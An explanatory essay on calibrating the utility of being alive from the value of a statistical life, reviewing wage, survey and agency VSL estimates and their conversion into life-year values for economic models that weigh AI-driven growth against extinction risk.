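# Calibrating the utility of being alive with the value of a statistical life

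## Why a model with death needs a value for being alive

Economists who study dangerous technologies have to compare extra income for the people who survive with the lives of the people who don't. Artificial intelligence is an extreme case because it might speed up economic growth and might also kill everyone. A model that includes both possibilities needs a number for how much better it is to be alive than dead. Economists usually get that number from what people pay, or demand in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. The rate at which people trade money for risk is called the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Economists calibrate the model by adjusting it until it reproduces those payments.

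In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the method to AI, asking how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. In one of his examples, the answer was either about one chance in three or about 4%, depending on a single parameter of the utility function. Because the result can change this much, it is useful to know what goes into the function.

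### Flow utility and curvature

The model is built on flow utility, u(c), the wellbeing a person gets in a year from consuming c that year. A convenient choice of units sets c = 1 to what an average person consumes today, which Jones puts at around $40,000 for the United States.

More consumption raises flow utility, but by less and less. An extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000. Economists call the gain from a small extra amount marginal utility, written u′(c), and the parameter γ, the curvature, fixes how fast it falls as consumption rises. The standard formula is

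u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

with a logarithmic version, u(c) = ū + log c, for the case γ = 1, where the fraction would otherwise divide by zero. Marginal utility works out to c^(−γ) in both versions. When consumption doubles, then, marginal utility falls by half if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2.

This difference grows as consumption rises. In the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to flow utility. With γ = 2, the part of utility that depends on consumption is −1/c. The first doubling from today's level adds 0.5, the next 0.25, and the one after that 0.125. The gains from endless doubling would total 1, so flow utility approaches ū but never reaches it. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) uses γ = 2 because separate bodies of research on saving, asset prices and labor supply all pointed to roughly that value.

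The remaining symbol, ū, is the intercept. It shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, so it does not affect marginal utility.

### When the constant matters

Most of economics can leave out ū because it doesn't affect the choices being studied. For example, suppose a person with c = 1 and γ = 2 is considering a career move that has a 95% chance of doubling her consumption and a 5% chance of halving it. Staying gives her a utility of ū − 1, and moving gives her an expected utility of 0.95 × (ū − 0.5) + 0.05 × (ū − 2) = ū − 0.575. Moving is better by 0.425 whatever the value of ū, because she gets ū in every outcome and it cancels.

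Now suppose the 5% branch is death, with a utility of zero (discussed below). She gets ū only if she survives, so the gamble is worth 0.95 × (ū − 0.5), while staying put is still worth ū − 1. The constant ū no longer cancels. Compared with staying put, the gamble adds 0.525 through consumption and subtracts 5% of ū, so she is indifferent when ū = 10.5.

| Intercept ū | Utility of staying at c = 1 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
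|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.475 | Gamble |
| 7 | 6 | 6.175 | Gamble |
| 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Either |
| 12 | 11 | 10.925 | Stay |

The person with ū = 7 and the person with ū = 12 have the same income and the same curvature of utility, so they would save and invest alike. An economist could not tell them apart even after watching those choices for decades. But the person with ū = 7 should accept a 5% chance of death in exchange for doubled consumption, and the person with ū = 12 should turn it down.

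The top row reflects a flaw in the utility function rather than a taste for risk. With γ = 2 and ū = 0, flow utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Death has a utility of 0, so every life is worse than death. Raising the chance of death in the gamble from 5% to 50% would raise expected utility from −0.475 to −0.25, and certain death would raise it to 0. The same problem arises for any γ above 1 when ū = 0, which is why Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, adds a positive constant to such a function before using it to study deadly technologies.

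Keeping the curvature γ below 1 would also avoid the problem, because the consumption term is then positive by itself. Hall and Jones observe that many earlier papers on the value of life restricted γ to between zero and one because they had no constant term. This is a bad reason to pick a value of γ, because γ also governs how people save and how they treat financial risk, and there is evidence about both. With a constant term in the function, an economist can choose γ based on that evidence and decide separately how good it is to be alive.

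### Why death can be zero

Setting the utility of death to zero can look like smuggling in a view about how bad death is. It isn't one, and Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, shows why. He considers a person with no heirs and no concern for others, who survives with probability p. Let a(c) be the utility of surviving with consumption c, and let M be the utility of not surviving, whatever that might be. Expected utility is

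p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M

Subtracting M from the utility of both states gives death a utility of zero and survival a utility of a(c) − M. This lowers the expected utility of every gamble by M, so their ranking doesn't change. Rosen's u(c) is the difference a(c) − M, and decisions depend on a(c) and M only through this difference.

We can test this with the table's second row. If we add 100 to the utility of being alive and to the utility of being dead, staying is worth 106 and the gamble 106.175, so the gamble is still better by 0.175. If we add 100 only to the utility of being alive, staying is still worth 106 but the gamble is worth 101.175, so the person now refuses it by a margin of 4.825.

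Setting the utility of death to zero is a choice of scale, like measuring altitude from sea level. Once the scale is fixed, the value of ū is a claim about what people prefer, and it can be wrong. Setting ū = 7 implies that an average life today is 6 units above death and that unlimited extra consumption could add only 1 more. No amount of consumption could then compensate a person living that life for a risk of death above one in seven. With ū = 12, the limit is one in twelve.

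### What the value of a statistical life measures

Since saving and investment choices can't be used to infer ū, the evidence must come from choices that change the chance of dying, such as how much people pay for safety. At c = 1 and γ = 2, a person with ū = 12 will pay nearly twice as much as a person with ū = 7 for the same small cut in risk (the ratio is 11 to 6), because she has nearly twice as much utility to lose and a dollar is worth the same to both of them.

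The US Environmental Protection Agency, which uses such payments to judge regulations, illustrates the VSL with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer person in the group would die that year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the VSL. The VSL can also be calculated from wages. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) suppose that workers want an extra $500 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of a fatal accident, which implies a VSL of $5 million.

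The EPA warns that the VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. That warning contains two distinctions. One is whether the person at risk is known. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling (1968) imagines a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas. Many strangers would mail in small donations for her. Few people would give money if they heard that, without a sales tax, hospitals would get worse and preventable deaths would rise slightly. The VSL applies to the second case, where nobody knows whose life is at stake.

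The other distinction is between a small risk and certain death, which can have very different prices in the model. To slightly reduce the risk of losing a single year of life, the person with ū = 7 pays at a rate of 6 years' consumption per year of life. If she faced certain death, she could give up at most six-sevenths of that year's consumption, because living on the remaining seventh would be no better than being dead. The large figure comes from dividing a small payment by a much smaller probability, so nobody has to be able to pay the full amount.

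Many economists dislike the term. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, reports one call for "euthanizing" it because the public takes it to mean a price on human beings, and the EPA has proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead. The philosopher John Broome, in the lecture *How to value a person’s life*, says he hates the word "statistical" because it suggests that these deaths matter less than others. Under expected utility theory, he points out, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death.

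The calibration depends heavily on Broome's point about proportionality, which lets an economist infer from a $100 payment for a tiny risk how much a person has at stake in staying alive. If people treat a risk of 1 in 100,000 as if it were 1 in 20,000, they will pay about five times too much for safety, and the economist will infer a u(c) about five times too large.

### Where the method came from

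An early model that included deaths but no value for being alive came from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. According to Banzhaf, RAND completed a study in 1950 of how to carry out an atomic strike on the Soviet Union. The study compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers, and recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. The analysts had given the aircrews' lives zero weight because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to work on how to value things that have no market price.

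Schelling's 1968 essay grew out of that work. It introduced the phrase "value of statistical life" and replaced the question of what a life is worth with an easier one: how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Rosen then worked out how such payments fit into a person's choices over a lifetime, with the utility of death set to zero.

Later economists applied the idea to entire populations. In 2003 William Nordhaus asked whether a person would rather keep the improvements in health since 1950 or the improvements in living standards, and estimated that the two were worth about the same. Murphy and Topel calibrated their model to a VSL of $6.3 million and valued the twentieth century's gains in life expectancy at more than $1.2 million for a representative American in 2000. Their utility function has no ū, but it has a subsistence level of consumption at which utility is zero,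 which is an equivalent assumption. With γ = 2, for example, an intercept of 7 corresponds to a subsistence level of one-seventh.

To explain why rich countries spend a growing share of income on health, Hall and Jones included the constant explicitly and solved for the value that would match a VSL of $3 million for Americans in their late thirties. They argued that an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, while a third car adds little to an already comfortable year.

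In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones applied the same utility function to technologies that can kill people. In the simplest version, which he calls a "Russian roulette" model, each generation decides whether to do research that will probably raise its consumption but has a small chance of killing it. This is the same gamble as in the table, with different numbers. If γ is 1 or more, generations eventually become rich enough that they stop doing research. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) replaces research with AI, and the death of one generation with human extinction.

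The full calibration goes in this order:

1. Choose an estimate of the VSL.
2. Convert it into the value of one year of life, and divide by a year's consumption to get the life-year ratio, v.
3. Choose γ, and solve for the ū that makes the model reproduce that ratio.
4. Test the result. Find the consumption level at which the model rates life and death as equal, compare its implications for health spending and income with the data, and set it beside surveys of life satisfaction.
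5. Decide whether a value inferred from small risks to individuals can stand in for the death of everyone at once.
6. Compute the largest extinction risk worth accepting for AI-driven growth, and the most that a society should pay to reduce such a risk.

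## Choosing an estimate of the value of a statistical life

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated in March 2026). Papers on AI risk more often use about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, divides $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 in 2023 and finds that the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Using DOT's 2023 figure of $13.2 million would instead give about 236 years. That difference of about a third carries through to every later step of the calibration.

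Economists look for the VSL in wages, in purchases of safety, and in surveys.

### Extra pay for dangerous jobs

Most estimates based on real choices come from wages. An economist takes data on a large number of workers, matches each worker's job to its rate of fatal accidents, and fits an equation like this one:

wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error

The other characteristics describe the worker, the job and the region. The coefficient β₁ is then the extra hourly pay that goes with one more unit of risk among workers who are otherwise alike. Suppose the fatality rate is measured in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, and β₁ is $0.05. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so she earns an extra $100 a year for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of dying that year. That gives a VSL of $10 million, as in the EPA's example.

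Most studies use the logarithm of the wage instead, because it fits the data better. In that case β₁ is a proportional increase in pay, and the economist also has to multiply by the wage. At $25 an hour, a coefficient of 0.002 gives the same five cents and the same $10 million. A coefficient of 0.001 would give a VSL of $5 million. So a difference of a tenth of one percent of a worker's pay can change the VSL from $5 million to $10 million, and many other differences between jobs affect pay by more than that.

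Published estimates vary widely. *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2018) collected 1,025 wage-based estimates from 68 studies, about 80% of them for American workers. The average was $12.0 million in 2015 dollars, with a standard deviation of $16.0 million.

### Purchases of safety and surveys

People also pay for safety outside work, and EPA gives smoke detectors and car safety options as examples. Suppose a detector costs $10 a year and lowers the owner's annual risk of dying by 1 in 200,000. Someone who understands this and buys one has a VSL of at least $2 million, and someone who understands it but doesn't buy one has a lower VSL, so either choice gives only a bound. To get a more precise estimate, economists compare products, such as cars, whose safer versions cost more.

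The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone applied similar reasoning to US states that raised their speed limits. They argued that these states must have valued the travel time saved more than the lives lost, which puts an upper bound on the VSL. In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) says he thinks this reads like a parody of economics. He points out that states don't have values, and that a bargain made in a legislature need not match what the public wants.

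Researchers can avoid having to interpret behavior by surveying people directly. They typically tell respondents their current risk of dying, describe something that would lower it, and ask whether they would pay a given price for it. Researchers can choose the risk and the population, but respondents don't actually have to pay. People also find small probabilities hard to think about. If the average respondent offers $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and also $100 to remove a 2-in-100,000 risk, the VSL is $10 million from the first answer and $5 million from the second. Good studies check for this, but the answers can still be unstable. When researchers repeated a survey in China after 11 years, the VSL was 25 times as high.

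The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a large meta-analysis of surveys in 2012. It recommended a VSL of $3 million in 2005 dollars for its member countries, with a range of $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Adjusting for inflation and income growth to 2022 raises the $3 million to about $4.6 million.

OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which replaced that study in 2025, combines estimates based on surveys, wages and purchases. It collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. For its recommended values, the OECD used only studies from 2009 onward and removed extreme outliers, which left 2,449 estimates from 156 studies. The statistical model, described in OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, treats each estimate as the sum of an overall average, separate deviations for the method, the study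 and the individual estimate, and sampling error. This keeps a study that reports fifty estimates from counting as much as fifty independent studies. The resulting values, in OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, are $7.1 million for the member countries, $8.4 million for the European Union and $8.5 million for the United States, all in 2022 dollars.

### What US agencies use now

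DOT starts from $9.1 million for 2012 and raises it each year with prices and real incomes, which gives $14.2 million for 2025. Its figure for 2016 was $9.9 million, so by DOT's method the $10 million used in AI papers is nearly a decade out of date.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same number. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, in 2025 dollars, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. HHS took its original range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million, in 2013 dollars, from a literature review and used the midpoint of $9.0 million as its central value. It updates these figures for inflation and real earnings, and assumes the VSL will keep growing by about 1.1% a year as earnings rise.

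The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on older evidence. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, compared with DOT's $12.5 million for that year. The EPA fitted a distribution to 26 estimates from 1974 to 1991, ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, and has adjusted them for inflation ever since. It concedes that they may reflect outdated preferences and poorly measured risks.

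In January 2026 the EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on power plant turbines. As Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, the agency no longer estimates the effects of these emissions on health at all, so it has no avoided deaths to multiply by a VSL. The New York Times reported that the agency's value of a life was now "effectively zero dollars," which is misleading as a statement about the VSL. The EPA's general guidance, in a version dated January 26, still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis.

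The EPA cited uncertainty as its reason. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that its new analysis devotes only six lines to the uncertainty in costs. The dispute is mostly about how pollution affects health, and it provides no new evidence about what people will pay to avoid a risk of death.

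In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance and went back to its previous valuation method, partly because the newer one gave the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation.

### Selective publication

A researcher who finds that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones may decide that something went wrong and not publish the result. If many researchers do this, the average of the published estimates will be too high.

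Economists look for this selection by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. Without selection, both groups should center on the same value, with the imprecise ones more spread out. If low and negative results are missing, the imprecise estimates that remain will be too high on average. To correct for this, economists usually measure how estimates rise with their standard errors and then predict what a study with no sampling error would find.

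Corrections for publication selection can be large. In 2012, Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles corrected the preferred estimates of 39 wage studies, which cut the average by 70–80%, to about $1.1 million. Masterman and Viscusi found that selection accounts for about 90% of the average VSL in published surveys.

Viscusi argues that the first of these results comes mostly from using one "best" estimate per study. Authors may prefer a number that agrees with earlier work, and this adds a second round of selection. When he used only the best estimates from his 68 studies, the correction reduced the average from $12.2 million to $3.5 million. When he used all 1,025 estimates, the correction reduced it only from $12.0 million to $8.1 million. Data quality does not fully explain this gap, because it remained among estimates that used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a more reliable count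 of workplace deaths. There the corrected average was $4.4 million for the best estimates and $11.4 million for all estimates. In *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates* (2014), an earlier analysis of estimates that used the census, Viscusi found no statistically significant selection, and his corrected ranges always included the values that agencies were using.

The larger sample isn't obviously the right one. It has about 15 estimates per study, many of them from alternative versions of the same regression, and an author who believes in a high VSL can report 15 high numbers as easily as one. But the extra estimates also include results that authors didn't choose to emphasize, and a test for selection needs those. On balance, $8.1 million looks more credible than $3.5 million, though the range should include the lower figure.

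The OECD made no correction for publication bias. It filled in some missing standard errors using the estimates themselves, which makes the usual test for this bias invalid for those estimates. It also notes that many surveys rule out negative answers by design, so a lack of negative estimates doesn't prove that anyone suppressed them. To reduce the problem, it searched for working papers and theses and kept the negative estimates it found. This helps, but it misses results that nobody wrote up.

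### Dorman's critique of the wage evidence

The wage method assumes that dangerous jobs pay more because workers insist on it. The economist Peter Dorman argues that the evidence doesn't show this, and Gelman finds him convincing. Dorman set out some of his reasons in the comments on Gelman's post.

Estimates of the VSL based on wages can be too low because people in dangerous jobs often cope by denying the danger. Consider a worker who faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death but believes that it is 1 in 20,000. If her true VSL is $10 million, she will accept the job for an extra $500. An economist who divides $500 by the actual risk will estimate her VSL at $5 million.

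Weak bargaining power also lowers the estimate. A worker with no other job to go to may have to accept the risk without extra pay, however much she wants to live. Dorman would not be surprised to find hazard pay on Alaskan fishing boats, where the danger is obvious and skilled workers are scarce. But he expects the relationship between risk and pay to vary widely between workplaces, and thinks economists should study this variation instead of averaging over it. If half of all workers get full compensation and the other half get none, the regression will give roughly half the true VSL, even if everyone values safety equally.

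Some commenters disagreed. They accepted that the older regressions, which add a few control variables to survey data, could not settle the question, but pointed to newer studies of Alaskan fishing crews and of how wages respond to safety inspections. Dorman answered that the fishing study doesn't separate the danger of working in bad weather from the misery of it. This would bias the VSL upward, because part of the extra pay is for being cold and wet. He had not yet read the inspection study closely, but he wanted to know how the effect differed between workers and to see direct evidence that plants lowered pay after becoming safer.

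Two cases from the same discussion suggest that hazard pay depends on how visible the hazard is. In the 1860s William Brewer visited a mercury mine in California where cleaning the condensers ruined men's health within days. The job paid $20 a day, and the mine always had volunteers. Today, workers who cut artificial stone for kitchen countertops breathe in dust that can destroy their lungs over many years. Safety officials who visited more than a hundred workshops in six months saw nobody wearing adequate protection during the most dangerous tasks. Workers who won't wear a respirator are unlikely to demand a wage premium that reflects the risk.

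The replies are good reason to believe that some workers get extra pay for risk, but much weaker reason to believe that the size of this premium accurately measures what those workers have at stake, which the calibration requires it to do.

### Surveys, wages and the people in the samples

Surveys offer a check on wage estimates, which may be unreliable. In the EPA's old list, the 21 wage estimates average $11.7 million and the five survey estimates average $6.2 million. The OECD, with newer data, finds no significant difference between estimates from surveys and those from observed choices. But this agreement may be partly artificial. Masterman and Viscusi suggest that well-known American estimates may have influenced which survey results researchers published. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell still hesitates to compare today's official figures with historical estimates because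 he considers the gaps between methods too large.

The two methods also study different people. Wage studies leave out children, retirees and everyone else without a job. In Viscusi's collection, 33% of the estimates come from samples of men only and 6% from samples of women only. Samples of blue-collar workers account for 17%, and samples of white-collar workers for 1%. The people who take the most dangerous jobs may also be those who mind danger least, in which case their wages understate what the average person would demand. Surveys can cover the whole adult population, which is the main reason to keep using them despite their other problems. (The VSL also changes with age, which matters when converting it to a value per year.)

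### Americans or the world's population

Human extinction would kill everyone, and most people are much poorer than Americans. For the world as a whole, the OECD recommends valuing a statistical life at $2.7 million in 2022 dollars. The average in its worldwide sample was $5.5 million, but most of the studies came from rich countries, so the OECD scaled the average down to match the income of the world's population.

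This number is less certain than the American one. Only 43 of the 156 studies come from low- and middle-income countries, and Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) also warn in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that researchers know less about what poorer populations would pay to reduce their risk of death. To estimate the VSL for an individual country, the OECD multiplies this number by the country's relative income, which gives about $240,000 for Tanzania. If the VSL falls faster than income, as some evidence suggests for poor countries, Tanzania's could be $127,000.

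A poorer person can have a lower VSL than a richer person and still have as much to lose by dying. Suppose one person consumes $4,000 a year and another $40,000, and each has a VSL of 200 times annual consumption. Their VSLs are $800,000 and $8 million. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to the first person, so the difference in VSL comes entirely from the value of money, and the two have the same utility at stake.

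The VSL and consumption figures used in the calibration should describe the same people. Both should be American in a model of how much the United States should spend to protect its own residents, and both should be for the whole world in a model of a decision on behalf of humanity. Dividing an American VSL by world consumption would make life look several times too valuable, and the error is easy to make because the American figures are much better known.

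The representative American in these models has average consumption, so the average VSL is the right one to use. (The OECD also calculates a value for the household with the median income, which in the United States is 20% lower.) To make the main estimates comparable, the table scales those from earlier years by the growth in DOT's series up to 2025, which is only a rough adjustment.

| Estimate for the United States | As published | Approximate value for 2025 |
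|---|---|---|
| Kearsley (HHS), high | $21.3 million (2025) | $21.3 million |
| Viscusi, all estimates using the census of deaths, corrected | $11.4 million (2015) | $16.9 million |
| DOT | $14.2 million (2025) | $14.2 million |
| Kearsley (HHS), central | $14.0 million (2025) | $14.0 million |
| EPA | $10.7 million (2022) | $12.2 million |
| Viscusi, all estimates, corrected | $8.1 million (2015) | $12.0 million |
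| OECD | $8.5 million (2022) | $9.7 million |
| Kearsley (HHS), low | $6.5 million (2025) | $6.5 million |
| Viscusi, best estimates only, corrected | $3.5 million (2015) | $5.2 million |

(Viscusi's samples also include some workers outside the United States.)

Reasonable values to use are $5 million, $10 million and $15 million. The middle value is close to the OECD's figure and makes it easy to compare results with the AI literature. The highest is slightly above what DOT and HHS use now, and someone who trusts the agencies should give it more weight than the middle one. The lowest allows for severe selective publication, but the most extreme corrections for it would put the VSL near $1 million.

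## Converting it into the value of one year of life

A VSL covers all the years a person has left, but flow utility u(c) covers only one. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones divides a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old by the 40 more years that person might live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Dividing again by annual consumption of about $40,000 gives a life-year ratio v of 6.25, which he rounds to 6.

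To see why this works, suppose a person consumes c every year, has L years left, and can pay a small amount p to lower her risk of dying today by a small probability ε. The payment costs her p × u′(c) in utility. The lower risk is worth ε × L × u(c) to her, because survival brings L more years of u(c) and death brings zero. She is indifferent when the two are equal, and then

VSL = p/ε = L × u(c)/u′(c)

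Dividing by L gives the value of a life-year, u(c)/u′(c), and dividing that by c gives v = u(c)/(u′(c)c). If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what she consumed in it. With curvature, v is usually higher, because u′(c)c counts every dollar she consumes at the utility of the last one, while u(c) includes the larger gains from the first few thousand dollars, which keep her fed and housed.

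The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are debatable. The choice of inputs matters because a higher v lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for growth.

### Which consumption figure

With the 2023 consumption figure of $56,000 that Jones uses in his 2025 paper, the ratio falls from 6.25 to about 4.5, only because this updates consumption but keeps the VSL at $10 million. With DOT's 2023 VSL of $13.2 million, a life-year is worth $330,000 and the ratio is 5.9. So someone who trusts the agencies' VSL can keep using 6, and someone who thinks $10 million was right for 2023 should use 4.5.

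Dividing by income instead of consumption would lower the ratio further. American GDP per person is around $85,000, which gives a ratio of 2.9. But GDP includes investment, which people don't consume this year, so consumption fits the definition of u(c) better.

People also value their free time. Murphy and Topel consider a 50-year-old man who earns and spends $60,000 a year. He has 4,000 hours a year to divide between work and leisure, and his time is worth $30 an hour, so his "full consumption," including the value of his leisure, is $120,000. They value a year of his life at $373,000, which is 6.2 times what he spends but only 3.1 times his full consumption.

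Either ratio can be correct if c means the same thing throughout the model. It would be wrong to include leisure in c when calibrating and then let AI multiply c by ten, because leisure is limited by the 24 hours in a day.

### How many years to divide by

The US health department does this conversion officially. Kearsley uses a 40-year-old because 40 is the average age in the studies behind the department's VSL. At current death rates, a 40-year-old American can expect 40.7 more years, so Jones's round number is accurate.

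Some 40-year-olds will die next year and others will live to 100. If all years count equally, the average is enough, but with discounting the spread matters too. Someone with an even chance of living 20 or 60 more years expects 40 on average, but at a discount rate of 3% those years have an expected present value of 21.3 years, compared with 23.1 for someone certain to live 40 more. Real lifespans vary less than in this example. Kearsley includes the probability of surviving to each age and still gets 23.1.

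The division also assumes that consumption stays constant. If a 40-year-old expects hers to grow by 2% a year, part of her $10 million reflects richer years to come, so the current year is worth a little less than the average. Correcting for this lowers v slightly, from 6.25 to about 5.9, whether γ is 1 or 2.

Health in old age makes more difference. Kearsley also counts years adjusted for health, in which a year with an illness or disability counts as less than one. By this measure a 40-year-old has only 33.6 years left, and each year in full health is worth about $298,000 if the VSL is $10 million. Jones's model gives every year the same utility, including years in a nursing home, so it needs the unadjusted count, which gives the value of an average year.

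### Discounting within a life

Most people care somewhat less about being alive at 79 than about being alive next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life far in the future counts for much less than a year now, and 40 years of life are equivalent to 23.1 years counted at full value. Dividing the $10 million VSL by 23.1 instead of 40 raises the value of a year to about $433,000.

The table applies several rates to a VSL of $10 million.

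| How the years are counted | Effective years | Value of a life-year | v at $40,000 of consumption | v at $56,000 of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, no discounting | 40 | $250,000 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 40 years at 1% | 32.8 | $305,000 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 40 years at 3% | 23.1 | $433,000 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| 40 years at 7% | 13.3 | $750,000 | 18.8 | 13.4 |
| Health-adjusted, no discounting | 33.6 | $298,000 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
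| Health-adjusted at 3% | 19.5 | $513,000 | 12.8 | 9.2 |

All the ratios are proportional to the VSL. A VSL of $5 million halves them and $15 million raises them by half, so the full range is about 2 to 28.

The 3% and 7% rates come from *Circular A-4*, the White House's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis. Using a VSL of $14.1 million, Kearsley values a life-year at $611,000 at the 3% rate and $1.03 million at the 7% rate. But the circular sets these rates for comparing costs and benefits in different years, and they needn't match how people weigh their own futures. Some studies of workers' choices imply rates of around 10%, while Jones's 2025 paper uses 1%.

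The conversion should use the same discount rate as the rest of the model. Suppose an economist values a life-year at $250,000 without discounting, then uses that value in a model where people discount their futures at 3%. A 40-year-old in that model has 23.1 effective years left, so her VSL is $5.8 million instead of the $10 million the model was supposed to match. *The A.I. Dilemma* has a mismatch of this kind, because Jones discounts future utility in the model but not in the conversion. Correcting it at a rate of 1% would raise his ratio from 6.3 to 7.6.

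### Whether a year is worth the same at every age

If every year of life had the same value, the VSL would be highest at birth and fall steadily with age. *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2008) tested this with American wages from 1993 to 2000. Earlier studies had mostly given all workers in an industry the same risk of death, even though older workers die on the job more often in nearly every industry. Aldy and Viscusi calculated separate death rates by age and found that the VSL rises and then falls. In 2000 it was $3.7 million for workers aged 18–24, $9.7 million for those aged 35–44, and $3.4 million for those aged 55–62.

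Part of that fall reflects differences between generations rather than aging. Workers who were 60 in 2000 had lower lifetime incomes than the generation that was 30, and richer people pay more for safety. To separate the two effects, Aldy and Viscusi ran 360 regressions, one for each age in each year, and adjusted the results for year of birth. After this adjustment, the VSL peaked at $7.8 million at age 46 and was still $5.1 million at 62, three times the unadjusted figure for that age.

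They converted these VSLs to values per life-year using a 3% discount rate. After the adjustment for birth year, a life-year was worth $302,000 on average and peaked at $401,000 at age 54. A year was worth more to a 62-year-old worker than to any worker under 40. The VSL at 18 was $3.4 million, or about $120,000 a year for someone with 60 years left.

Young people usually can't borrow against their future earnings, so, like poorer people, they have a low VSL because they have little money. That is a more plausible explanation than an 18-year-old getting less than a third as much out of a year as a 54-year-old. Consumption seems to explain much of the pattern at older ages too. In *Lifecycle Consumption and the Age-Adjusted Value of Life*, Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak also found that the VSL rises and falls with age, and attributed this largely to how consumption changes over a lifetime. After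 they accounted for consumption, the VSL was fairly flat between 51 and 65.

Wage studies provide little evidence about retired people, so Murphy and Topel rely on theory. In their model, the value of a life-year peaks at over $350,000 around age 50 and falls by more than half by age 80. They infer the decline from spending, which falls by about 2% a year after 50, and attribute it to worsening health, which makes consumption less enjoyable.

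In their model, a lifelong disability doesn't change what a person would pay to live longer, because it lowers the enjoyment of being alive and the enjoyment of an extra dollar by the same proportion. Only changes in health during a person's life affect the value of one year relative to another.

*The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024) estimated the VSL from what 22,206 Americans aged 67 and over paid for medical care and how much the care improved their chances of survival. The study used regional differences in the supply of care, which lead similar patients to spend different amounts. Simply comparing patients who spent more with those who spent less would be misleading, because sicker people spend more and die sooner.

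The average VSL was just under $1 million at age 67. A life-year was worth about $70,000 to people in their late 60s, $40,000 to those in their mid-70s and $20,000 to those in their early 90s. Health made a large difference, which Murphy and Topel's model would not lead us to expect for lasting differences in health between people. At 67, the VSL was nearly $2 million for people who called their health excellent and $0.6 million for those who called it good.

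These estimates are imprecise, with confidence bands for the value of a life-year reaching $400,000 for people in their late 60s and $100,000 for those in their early 90s. Ketcham and colleagues consider the estimates consistent with the values obtained by spreading wage-based VSLs over a lifetime. That is fair for the younger group, but even the upper limit for the older group is well below Jones's $250,000.

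A constant value per year therefore describes people's behavior poorly, but it may still be a usable average. Suppose the years after 67 are worth only $70,000 each. Thirteen of them add up to $0.9 million, so the 27 years before must be worth the other $9.1 million, or $337,000 each. With consumption of $40,000, that would raise v for a working-age year from 6.3 to 8.4. A model of extinction has to count both groups of years, so the average of $250,000 is the better number for it.

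### The dispute over older and younger lives

Age matters much more to regulators, because many rules mainly protect older people. *Valuing Statistical Life Using Seniors' Medical Spending* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2023), an earlier version of the Medicare study, cites an EPA estimate that people over 65 account for 75% of the premature deaths that air pollution rules prevent.

A rule that prevents 1,000 deaths among 75-year-olds with 12 years left to live has a benefit of $10 billion at $10 million per death. If a regulator instead values each remaining year at $433,000 and discounts future years at 3%, the benefit is $4.3 billion. At the $40,000 per year that Ketcham and colleagues estimate for people in their mid-70s, it is $0.4 billion.

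The economic argument for the lower figures is that the benefits of a rule should reflect what the people it protects would pay for them. If they would pay $0.4 billion and the rule costs them $5 billion, they would rather keep the money. Ketcham and colleagues conclude that applying workers' VSLs to the elderly can overstate these private benefits tenfold. They take no position on how much weight society should give each group.

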